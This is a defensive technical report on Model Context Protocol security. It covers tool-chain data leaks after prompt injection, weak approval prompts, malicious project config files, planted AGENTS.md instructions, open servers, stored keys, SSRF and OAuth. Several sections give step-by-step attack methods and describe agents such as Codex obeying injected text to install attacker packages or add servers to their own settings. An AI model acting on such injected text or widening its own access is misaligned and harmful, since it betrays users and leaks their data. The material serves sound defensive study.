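Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the three capabilities in 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools. They ran the tools and confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 of them, across 370 servers. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two servers had all three capabilities, so most of the danger they found comes from combining servers.

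These counts are probably low. The team had flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky before running the tests, and about 30% of the servers needed accounts or credentials that were hard to get.

The researchers then built ten chains of three tools each, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They turned on automatic execution in Cursor and asked it to fetch a page containing injected text. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email through Gmail, worked eight times. The chain that never worked combined tools for web pages, work plans and a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model was less likely to combine tools so unrelated to each other.

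They also tested the Gmail chain with different models and hosts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The choice of model clearly matters, but the test used only three styles of injected text, and the researchers didn't adapt them to the models that resisted.

### Why approving each call misses the combination

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, so the user in the GitHub case had several chances to stop the leak. But the calls look like ordinary work. The user asked for the issue to be read, reading a file in one's own repository is routine, and developers propose changes by creating pull requests. Each confirmation prompt covers a single call, so it doesn't show the harm, which comes from moving data from a private place to a public one.

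A user could have discovered that only at the last prompt, by reading the whole text of the pull request and recognising the private details. With the web server in the table, the only clue would be a few extra characters in a long address.

A user who chooses "Always allow" loses even this chance. The GitHub server uses the same tool, `get_file_contents`, for public and private repositories, so a user who allows it while working on the Pacman game may also have allowed it for every private repository. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users turn on full automatic approval.

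People who do see the prompts often approve them anyway. Willison reports on an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A chain of calls that each look harmless should be even harder to catch than a single dangerous command.

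Anthropic used the study to argue for auto mode, in which Claude Code screens actions instead of asking the user about each one. It estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent evidence before he believes it defeats the trifecta. His example is a software package whose instructions require the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. A malicious helper can steal everything the agent can read, yet the command that starts it looks like any other setup step.

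## Project files that start tools when a folder is opened

In the attacks on Cursor and Windsurf, the attacker had to trick an agent into adding a launch command to a settings file. An attacker who supplies the whole project can put the command there in advance. Several coding tools started MCP servers from such files as soon as the user opened the folder, in some cases before the user had agreed to anything.

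### One setup for the whole team

Suppose everyone on a team building a travel website uses the weather server and a server for the test database. Each developer could configure both by hand, but it's easier to keep the settings in the project's repository. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives this as the reason for Claude Code's project settings. A developer who clones the project, or downloads a copy of its repository, gets the same configuration as their teammates.

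Cursor looks for MCP servers in a project's `.cursor` folder, Amazon Q in `.amazonq/mcp.json`, Claude Code in `.mcp.json`, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in `.codex/config.toml`. All of these files can name programs to launch, so anyone who can change a repository can add commands that their colleagues' coding tools may run. A developer who opens a stranger's project faces the same risk. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that reviewers tend to see configuration files as metadata and check them less carefully than code.

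Attackers have used project files against real victims. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a malicious project, and VS Code then ran a task defined in the project. It also mentions three malicious packages that installed *hooks* for Claude Code. Hooks are commands that an agent runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. Vaughan (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Miasma worm used stolen GitHub tokens to add such files to repositories, with hooks for fifteen tools including Codex.

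These attacks used editor tasks and hooks. The flaws in MCP settings described next come from researchers' demonstrations.

### MCPoison: a new command under an approved name

Cursor did ask before starting a server from a project, but only the first time. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe how they exploited this at the security company Check Point:

1. The attacker, who can change a shared repository, adds an MCP entry with a harmless command.
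2. A colleague opens the project, sees Cursor's approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the server's name.
4. The colleague fetches the latest version of the project or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without a prompt.

Cursor tied the approval to the name, so it treated the new command as already approved by the user. In the researchers' test, the replacement opened a reverse shell every time the victim opened the project. The attack resembles a rug pull on a tool description, except that the attacker changes the program itself and doesn't need to manipulate a model.

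The main obstacle for the attacker is step 1. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker must modify a trusted file in a shared repository or on the victim's machine. Someone who can edit files on the victim's machine can often run programs there already, so the attack adds little. Modifying a file in a shared repository suits a malicious colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's account. Such a person could also hide malicious code in the project itself, but it would do nothing until somebody ran it, and reviewers would be more likely to look there.

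Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new prompt. Tenable gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and reports no exploitation before the disclosure.

### Claude Code: servers that started before the user answered

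When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. Check Point found three flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings around this dialog, and a fourth followed in March 2026. The version numbers below come from Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI.

| What the project's settings contained | What went wrong | CVE | Fix |
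|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Commands ran after the user trusted the folder, with no separate approval | None given | Clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of the project's MCP servers | Servers started before the user answered the dialog | CVE-2025-59536 | Version 1.0.111 |
| A different address for Anthropic's service | Claude Code sent the user's API key there before the user answered | CVE-2026-21852 | Version 2.0.65 |
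| A mode that skips permission checks | Claude Code skipped the trust dialog | CVE-2026-33068 | Version 2.1.53 |

The second flaw involved two files in the same repository: `.mcp.json`, which listed the servers, and `.claude/settings.json`, which could approve them all with the setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers`. The setting was meant to save teammates from approving each server, but it also let the attacker behind a malicious project approve their own servers. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a harmless command that opened the calculator, it appeared on top of the dialog before the user had answered.

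Anthropic's fix made servers wait for the user's approval even when the project contained that setting. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* gave the flaw a score of 8.7 and, in November 2026, listed it as not known to be exploited.

The third flaw did not let an attacker run code on the victim's computer, but the stolen key could expose a whole team's files. Anthropic lets developers keep shared files in a workspace, and any key for the workspace works on all of them. The service did not allow uploaded files to be downloaded, so the researchers had Claude produce identical copies and downloaded those.

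### Amazon Q: AWS and Wiz disagree about the prompt

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that runs inside editors such as VS Code. In April 2026, Wiz found that it started whatever servers a project listed once the user opened the folder and activated the assistant.

The new process also received all of the user's environment variables, which for cloud developers often include AWS credentials. The official MCP kits for Python and TypeScript withhold most of these variables. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, a test command used the developer's active AWS login.

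Wiz writes that there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check", but AWS's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), says the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted." According to The Hacker News (2026), Wiz's point was that there was no *separate* prompt for MCP servers. That would fit AWS's account if users had already trusted the folder in the editor.

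That doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, because Wiz also says that nothing prevented the servers from starting in untrusted folders. A developer who declined to trust a project was therefore safe by AWS's account but not by Wiz's. The public vulnerability record uses AWS's wording. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.5 or 7.8, depending on the version of the scoring system, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)* lists exploitation as "none".

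Amazon fixed the flaw on 12 May, about three weeks after Wiz reported it. The fix is in version 1.65.0 of Language Servers for AWS, a component that the assistant's plugins share. Amazon Q now shows a prompt for servers from a project and lets the user reject the command. The bulletin recommends newer releases because it also covers a flaw with symbolic links, fixed in 1.69.0. Both fixes are in plugin versions 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors and 2.7.4 for Eclipse, and in version 1.94.0.0 of the toolkit for Visual Studio. AWS says the component normally updates itself, so most users only had to reload the editor.

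### What one keypress grants

Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536 kept the automatic approval setting, so a project could still use it after the user had trusted the folder. Utevsky demonstrated this on Claude Code 2.1.129. A developer clones a project, starts Claude Code and presses Enter at the trust dialog. The project's server then starts with all the developer's permissions, before the model has done anything. The attacker can put the whole program in the arguments of the server's configuration entry, so a reviewer would find no suspicious script.

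An earlier dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off. This was apparently the clearer warning that Anthropic introduced after Check Point's first report. Version 2.1 replaced it with a question about whether the user created or trusts the project, and a note that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

Utevsky says the new dialog no longer mentions code execution, which is slightly unfair because the dialog does use the word "execute". But the word "here" is misleading, because the server can read files anywhere on the computer, including SSH keys and other projects. Most users would also think the dialog describes what Claude might do later, not a program that starts as soon as they press Enter.

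Three other command-line agents also started project servers after the user accepted the dialog, and all four had "trust" as the default answer:

| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP | Dialog lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, but the server's name alone isn't much help. An attacker can call the server "linter", after a common tool for checking code, and few developers would question it.

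Anthropic declined Utevsky's report. It considers the dialog the security boundary for the project's configuration, so a user who accepts it consents to everything in that configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because the command ran *before* the user answered, and running a command after the user accepts is intended behavior.

The distinction is clear and consistent, and Utevsky accepts Anthropic's right to draw it. He objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to, and points to a difference in the warnings they see. If a project tries to turn off permission checks for Claude's own tools, a second dialog appears in red with "No, exit" as the default. A project that starts its own program gets no second dialog, although that program can do at least as much damage and doesn't depend on what the model decides. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect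 different parts of the product and that the red dialog is an extra layer of defence. That may explain why Anthropic doesn't class the missing dialog as a vulnerability, but it isn't a reason to leave the dialog out.

Anthropic's argument is weakest where there's no trust dialog. Companies also run Claude Code on build machines, which test proposed changes automatically. The official GitHub action for this skips the dialog and enables the project's servers, so a pull request that adds an `.mcp.json` can start a program on the build machine. Utevsky tested this attack on a repository Adversa AI owned, and the program sent out a secret he had planted. He recommends running Claude Code automatically only on changes that a person has reviewed.

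### Trust today, new files tomorrow

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how, in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder also covered every later change to its files, whoever made it. Even a developer who read every file before trusting the folder could end up trusting changes they had never seen. This is the MCPoison problem on a larger scale, since Cursor's approval was tied to one named server.

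Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. According to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic labelled the report "Informative", OpenAI labelled it "P5/Informational" and Google labelled it "Won't Fix".

The vendors have a reasonable case, since developers fetch and run their colleagues' code all day and don't want a prompt for every changed file. But fetching code doesn't normally run it. A developer may open the agent to have it review a colleague's latest change, and a command in that change may run before the review begins.

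OpenAI has since changed this for hooks. From version 0.129.0, Codex stores a hash of each hook's definition and skips any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. Datadog Security Labs found in August 2026 that Codex did not require this review for a project's MCP servers, which could start once the user trusted the folder. An attacker could therefore avoid the review by moving a command from a hook to an MCP entry.

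Datadog's researchers got Claude Code to run their own program without using a hook or an MCP server. Project settings can change `PATH`, the list of folders in which the operating system looks for programs. The researchers put a program called `git` in the project and listed its folder first in `PATH`. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup, so it ran their program instead of the real Git. A separate approval for MCP servers wouldn't prevent this attack, though it would still be worth having.

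### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security found a case in which the attacker didn't need to supply a project. The company published *Markdown Is the New Executable* on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The research began with a real attack, in which a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, a malicious JavaScript package. Forever's software blocked the installation, and the company traced the attempt to `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file in the Downloads folder.

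Because an `AGENTS.md` file is plain text, operating systems don't apply the warnings they show for downloaded programs. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) gives the fullest account of the attack, which the researchers reproduced like this:

1. The victim, or an agent browsing on their behalf, visits a web page that saves `AGENTS.md` to the Downloads folder without asking.
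2. The victim later starts Codex in that folder and gives it any task.
3. Codex reads the file and, before starting on the task, adds an MCP server called "project tools" to its own settings.
4. Codex installs the attacker's package.

Codex uses the settings from step 3 in every folder, so it launches the attacker's command again each time the victim starts it, even in an unrelated project. Deleting the text file doesn't remove the command.

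Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. The researchers' explanation is that a web page delivered it, but their tests show only that this is possible. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that BleepingComputer, a security news site, confirmed that a page could deliver a harmless file this way.

Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, but Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts, so it's hard to know how precise this rate is. Most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator instead of the actual package, which the researchers ran only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The rate also applies only after the victim has started Codex in a Downloads folder that Codex trusts because the victim has worked there before. The file contained 13 KB of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines,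 and its length seems to have helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

About half of Forever's customers worked in their Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers may not be typical, because Forever sells security for AI agents.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different attack for it. They used a `CLAUDE.md` file to ask the agent to save a new address for Anthropic's service, which they presented as a company gateway. Claude did so about half the time, which gave the researchers the user's login token and control of the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code in the same session. These rates can't be compared directly with Codex's because the attacks had different goals.

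The Claude Code attack used the same setting as CVE-2026-21852. Utevsky writes that Anthropic blocked this setting in project files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu say only that Claude Code now waits for the user to trust the folder before sending anything. The attack fits Donenfeld and Vanunu's account better, since it took effect when Claude Code next started in that folder.

Help Net Security reports no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. Forever's researchers argue that neither company has anything to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. OpenAI did respond to an earlier report, which NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes. In that attack, a malicious code library wrote the `AGENTS.md`, and OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised library. That reasoning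 doesn't apply to Forever's case, because the victim had installed nothing malicious before Codex read the file.

The researchers are too generous to the vendors. Codex may be right to follow `AGENTS.md`, but that doesn't mean a text file in one folder should be able to add a server for every folder. Codex could show the user the command and require approval before making that change. It could also avoid trusting Downloads automatically, since websites can write to it.

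### What should an approval cover?

The table compares four things a tool could tie the user's approval to, and shows whether the tool would ask again after a later change.

| Later change | The folder | The server's name | The full entry | The entry and the script it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new server appears | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A known server gets a different command | No | No | Yes | Yes |
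| The command stays the same, but its script changes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The script loads a changed file or downloads new code | No | No | No | No |

When a user approves a single server, the server's name is the worst thing to tie the approval to, because the attacker controls the name and it has no effect on what runs. But Utevsky recommends a one-time approval "per server name" for Claude Code, which, taken literally, would recreate the MCPoison vulnerability.

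The full entry has to include the environment variables as well as the command and arguments, or an attacker could use `PATH` to change which program the command starts. A tool can store either the entry itself or a hash of it, since both detect the same changes. Comparing the values would be better than comparing the raw text, because an added space then wouldn't cause a needless prompt.

The user also has to see what they approve. Utevsky mentions another Adversa AI finding, DeepJack, in which a link opened Cursor's dialog for installing a server with a command so long that the harmful part scrolled out of view. If the user accepts it, the tool will protect that approval even though the command is harmful.

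If the approval is tied to the entry and the command is `python weather_server.py`, an attacker who can change that script in the project can do so without triggering a new prompt. Datadog Security Labs points out that the hashes Codex uses for hooks have the same limit. The tool could hash the script as well, but an attacker could then change a file that the script loads, and a team developing its own server would get a prompt after every edit. Commands such as `npx` can also fetch a new version of a package without any change in the project, unless the entry specifies an exact version.

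For a project with known contributors, the full entry is probably the best compromise. It catches new and altered commands, which are rare enough for people to read the prompts, and leaves the scripts to ordinary code review. For a stranger's project, no approval of this kind is enough, because the first version may already be malicious. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to open such projects only in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

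## Servers that answer anyone: missing logins and stored keys

Anyone who knows the address of a remote server without a login can call its tools. This attack is easier than one that uses a malicious project file, which does nothing until a developer opens the folder.

The MCP specification allows servers to run without a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the login rules changed. The first version didn't require remote servers to have a login. The March 2025 revision made OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account, mandatory for logging in over HTTP, but servers can still choose not to ask for a login. According to Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, the protocol also lets developers decide how a server stores its credentials and what privileges it has.

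*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) attributes the missing logins to MCP's original STDIO transport, where the operating system already controls who can talk to the server. The HTTP transport came later, and the SDKs don't turn on a login by default. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once had the same default, and many operators had to secure their installations afterwards.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

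Suppose the supplier of the weather server puts it on a public address without a login. A stranger can send it `tools/list` and get back descriptions of its tools and the inputs they take. The stranger can then write a `tools/call` message by hand, without a model. Approval prompts don't help, because the host shows them and the stranger isn't using the operator's host.

The server answers the call by querying the forecasting service with its own key. The stranger never sees the key but still uses it, at the operator's expense. The same applies to a server that holds a database password or a cloud account's credentials. Knostic, a security company, gives the example of a stranger who makes such a server repeatedly rent the most expensive cloud machines available.

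Some servers are open on purpose. A server that only returns public bus timetables may not need a login, so counting open servers doesn't show how many are vulnerable.

### Five attempts to count them

In July 2025, Knostic searched Shodan with more than 100 filters, looking for MCP's name, fragments of its messages and common paths such as `/mcp`. A script then sent each candidate server MCP's opening message and checked the form of the reply. To test whether a server required a login, Knostic requested its list of tools but never called any of them. Goldberg writes in *Exposing the Unseen* that all the servers Knostic discovered were insecure, but Knostic had checked only 119 of the 1,862 by hand.

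Later studies found servers in different ways:

- Zhou and colleagues used Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, which gave them 28,715 candidates. They kept those that answered the opening message correctly. When they reviewed 100 of these by hand, only one turned out not to be an MCP server.
- Censys, a company that scans the internet itself, built a probe that lists a server's tools, resources and prompts. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* stresses that it never ran any of the tools.
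- Padilla combined eleven sources, including package registries and records of web certificates, and scanned four times in July 2026. Unlike Knostic and Censys, Padilla also called tools, with test inputs meant to reveal vulnerabilities.
- Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from two public registries, the official one and Smithery, but called no tools.

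| Study | Date | Servers found | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | July 2025 | 1,862 | All 119 that it checked |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | 106 of the 464 found in one scan |
| Sohail | Published September 2026 | 76 reachable | 7 |

The totals are weak evidence of growth. Censys had counted over 21,000 servers by 6 May, eight days after the figure in the table, but it had only started scanning on 24 April and was still finding servers that already existed. Other sources count different things. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization. The 15,465 servers in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the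 Jungle* (2026) are marketplace listings, including any that require a login.

Of the 414 servers in Padilla's full audit, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of these used a fixed token or an API key instead, so they weren't all open. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its ethics section describes testing only servers with no authentication requirement.

Sohail found few open servers, mostly because of one company's policy. Of the 63 servers behind a login, 53 came from Smithery, which requires a login for every server it hosts. Among the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, ten required a login and seven were open. This suggests that hosting platforms can greatly reduce the number of open servers by requiring a login by default, though developers who choose Smithery may also be more careful. Sohail overstates the specification in writing that it requires OAuth for all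 hosted servers. The study also dates its measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner it used, so its dates are doubtful.

That scanner rated all seven open servers safe, but it looks for poisoned tool descriptions and can't show whether a stranger could misuse a legitimate tool. Sohail also points out that logins stop outside researchers from checking a server's descriptions before anyone connects to it.

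### Did the open servers expose anything?

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues picked at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer management server, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers, and email and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which received the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

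Censys classified servers by the names of their tools. It listed 1,056 services as able to query databases and 687 as able to control a system. About 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. One server appeared to run on somebody's laptop and offered a command shell and access to the clipboard. But a name doesn't prove that a tool works, or that a database contains real data. The most alarming server, `prod-corp-mcp-server`, seemed to expose production settings and API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a honeypot, a decoy for attracting attackers.

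Padilla's tests led to 68 security advisories. So far 19 are public, including one that describes SQL injection in a document search tool. Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run shell commands without a login. Censys had found the same number of services in its system control category three months earlier, although the two studies counted different things. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure needs checking. Padilla acknowledges that one person did all the manual verification.

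MCP servers for well-known projects have the same flaws. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in the servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service. The problems included missing authentication, and the Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

These studies measured what strangers could reach. A scan from outside can't show whether an attacker has already used a server, because that information would be in the operator's logs.

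### Keys in the settings file

A host may present credentials to a remote server, which may then present other credentials to the service behind it, such as a mailbox or a database. The scans tested whether servers require the first kind. Skverer (2025) examined the second kind for the security company Astrix in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*.

Astrix collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and used a language model to analyze their README files. It found that 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% rely on static credentials, meaning long-lived API keys and personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. For another 26.4%, the model couldn't identify the type of credential. The 88% is the sum of these three groups, so it may include some servers in the last group that don't need credentials, as Skverer also suspects.

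The sample is also smaller than the headline figure, because about 30% of the downloaded repositories weren't real MCP servers. Skverer estimates that the collection covers 19% of some 20,000 servers, or about 3,800. The percentages are best read as rough estimates of what users would do if they followed the documentation.

For a local server, the documentation often tells users to put the key in the host's settings file:

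```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["weather_server.py"],
      "env": { "FORECAST_KEY": "the user's secret key" }
    }
  }
}
```

The host passes the key to the server as an environment variable. Astrix found that 79% of API keys are passed this way. The key also stays in the configuration file as readable text, so any program running as the user can usually copy it, and a developer may accidentally upload it to a shared repository. In the first tool poisoning experiment on Cursor, the researchers stole this file and one other.

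Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that developers can't always avoid static keys, because many services don't support OAuth. The operator of a remote server can store the key on the server. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warns that such a server may not distinguish between users, in which case everyone who can call it gets the key's full rights.

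Astrix released a free tool that keeps the key in a protected store, currently Amazon's, instead of the settings file, and gives it to the server at launch. Skverer concedes that the key may still give too much access and stay valid too long, although a store makes it easier to replace keys regularly. The tool can't protect an open server, which will still use the key for anyone who asks.

### MCP Inspector: a web page that reached a private service

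Developers often leave out a login when a program accepts connections only from their own computer. This is risky because a web page may still be able to attack the program. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how researchers at Oligo Security attacked MCP Inspector, the MCP project's debugging tool, this way in a demonstration with no real victims.

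Inspector has two parts, a web interface that runs in the developer's browser and a proxy that connects the interface to MCP servers. The proxy can start a local server, so it accepts the name of a command to run. Before version 0.14.1, it didn't check who had sent the request. The attack works like this:

1. The developer starts Inspector, for example with the official Python SDK's `mcp dev` command, and leaves it running.
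2. The developer visits a web page that the attacker controls, such as a blog post about MCP.
3. Code in the page has the browser send a request to the proxy on the developer's own computer, naming a command.
4. The proxy runs the command with the developer's permissions.

The request reaches the proxy from the same computer because the developer's browser sent it. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies, but they often let it send the request. The request alone started the command, so the attacker didn't need to read the reply. The researchers used the address 0.0.0.0, which can lead to the user's own computer and which several browsers failed to block.

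They also showed that *DNS rebinding* would work. In this technique, the attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the page, and then to the victim's own computer. The browser treats the page's requests to that computer as requests to the site the page came from.

Another researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, before Oligo did on 18 April. Tenable also describes discovering it. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), dates from 13 June and gives a severity score of 9.4.

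Since version 0.14.1, Inspector has created a secret token when it starts, and the proxy refuses requests without that token, which an attacker's page doesn't have. That version also made the proxy check the `Origin` and `Host` headers, which the browser sets in a web request. `Origin` identifies the site that the page came from, and `Host` gives the hostname in the requested URL. A page can't forge either header, so the check also protects against DNS rebinding.

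A year later, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a similar problem. Google had added two settings to restrict which sites could connect, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), one part of the code still signaled to browsers that any site was allowed. This affected only connections using the protocol's oldest version. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a more general weakness in which both settings allowed every site by default. Toolbox printed a warning at startup, but a developer who overlooked it had no protection.

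### Tools that fetch any address

An attacker can also use an MCP server to reach machines that aren't on the public internet. *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

Suppose a company's server has a tool that fetches a web page from an address the model supplies. An attacker can't open the company's internal staff directory, but the server can because it is on the same network. If the tool accepts the directory's address, it fetches the page and returns it. On many cloud machines, the most valuable target is the metadata service, which programs on the machine can reach at an internal address to get temporary credentials.

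A login reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An authorised user's model may read a stranger's text and follow an instruction in it to fetch an internal address, so the attacker doesn't need to log in.

#### Google, JPMorgan and public bodies

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed SSRF flaws found by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one for Veterans Affairs claims. Much of this is Mohiuddin's own account, but an official record supports the Google case.

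That flaw was also in MCP Toolbox for Databases. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected and gives Google's severity score of 8.0. Toolbox could send web requests to a service the operator chose, with the model supplying part of the path. A crafted path could make that service reply with a redirect, which tells the requester to look for the page at another address. Toolbox followed the redirect without checking where it led, even if that was an internal system.

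The JPMorgan server had two tools that fetched content, one that checked the address against a list of permitted domains and one that fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the original didn't have the flaw. DINUM's server fetched addresses supplied with the data on France's open-data platform.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and would appear in teams that share no code, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that large, unrelated organisations make this mistake. But a researcher who checks many servers for one flaw will find several cases even if the flaw is fairly rare. Padilla's audit found signs of SSRF in 29 of 414 servers, or 7%, which gives a rough idea of the rate.

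Even this figure is uncertain, because the tests often relied on timing. In Padilla's main example, a request to the metadata service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that its credentials were therefore accessible. But a metadata service usually replies almost at once, so the delay could also mean that the connection timed out. Padilla responsibly chose not to retrieve any credentials, so the question remains open.

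#### The standard repair

If a tool needs only a few sites, the server should accept only those. Weaviate, for example, restricted the affected settings to Google's own services. A tool that must fetch arbitrary web pages needs more checks:

1. Look up the numerical IP address behind the domain name, and refuse the request if the address is private, belongs to the server's own machine or leads to a metadata service.
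2. Connect to the address that passed the check instead of looking up the name again. Otherwise an attacker can change the address in between, which is DNS rebinding once more.
3. Either refuse redirects or repeat the check for each one.

Google's fix follows this pattern, with a guard against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

These checks are easy to get wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, a server for fetching web pages, with a severity score of 9.2 and no known exploitation. The flaw was in `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, whose names suggest they were meant to prevent it. Operators should also use a firewall to block the server from internal addresses it doesn't need, so that a mistake in the code doesn't expose the whole network.

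## Signing in to remote servers: the OAuth flow, its attacks and the July 2026 revision

An operator who wants to restrict access to a remote server has to make callers log in. MCP uses OAuth for this, so the user doesn't have to give the client a password. During login, the client, the user's browser and two servers exchange a long series of messages, and an attacker can exploit several of them.

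Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, covers only the HTTP transport. A local server that uses STDIO should get its credentials from its environment variables instead.

### From a refused request to a token

In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the *resource server*, which holds what the user wants to reach, and the MCP client is the *client*. The *authorization server* signs the user in and issues access tokens. One operator may run both servers, or the MCP server may rely on another company's authorization server.

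Suppose the weather server, at `weather.example`, starts charging for forecasts and has its users sign in at `login.example`. The first connection goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The weather server refuses it with HTTP error 401 and gives the address of its *protected resource metadata*, a file that names its authorization servers.
2. The client fetches this file, and then a second one from `login.example` that lists the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens. The second file also contains the *issuer*, a web address that identifies the authorization server.
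3. The client looks up or obtains its *client ID*, which tells the authorization server which application is asking.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It then opens the sign-in address in the user's browser and passes along its client ID, the hash, the weather server's address and the *scopes*, or permissions, that it wants. It also gives a *redirect URI*, the address to which the browser should return afterwards.
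5. The user signs in and agrees to the scopes on a consent page.
6. `login.example` sends the browser to the redirect URI with an *authorization code*, which the client can exchange for a token.
7. The client sends the code and its random secret to `login.example`, which checks the secret against the hash from step 4 and returns an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request. The weather server checks that it is the token's *audience*, meaning the server for which `login.example` issued it.

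Using a secret and its hash this way is called PKCE (proof key for code exchange). Someone who steals only the code in step 6 can't redeem it, because they don't have the secret. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE.

The user takes part only in step 5. By then, the client has already fetched files from addresses that the weather server supplied and opened another in a browser, even though it may never have contacted that server before. The Model Context Protocol's security best practices warn that a malicious server can supply addresses on a private network. A client that runs in a data centre therefore needs the same protection against server-side request forgery as a tool that fetches web pages.

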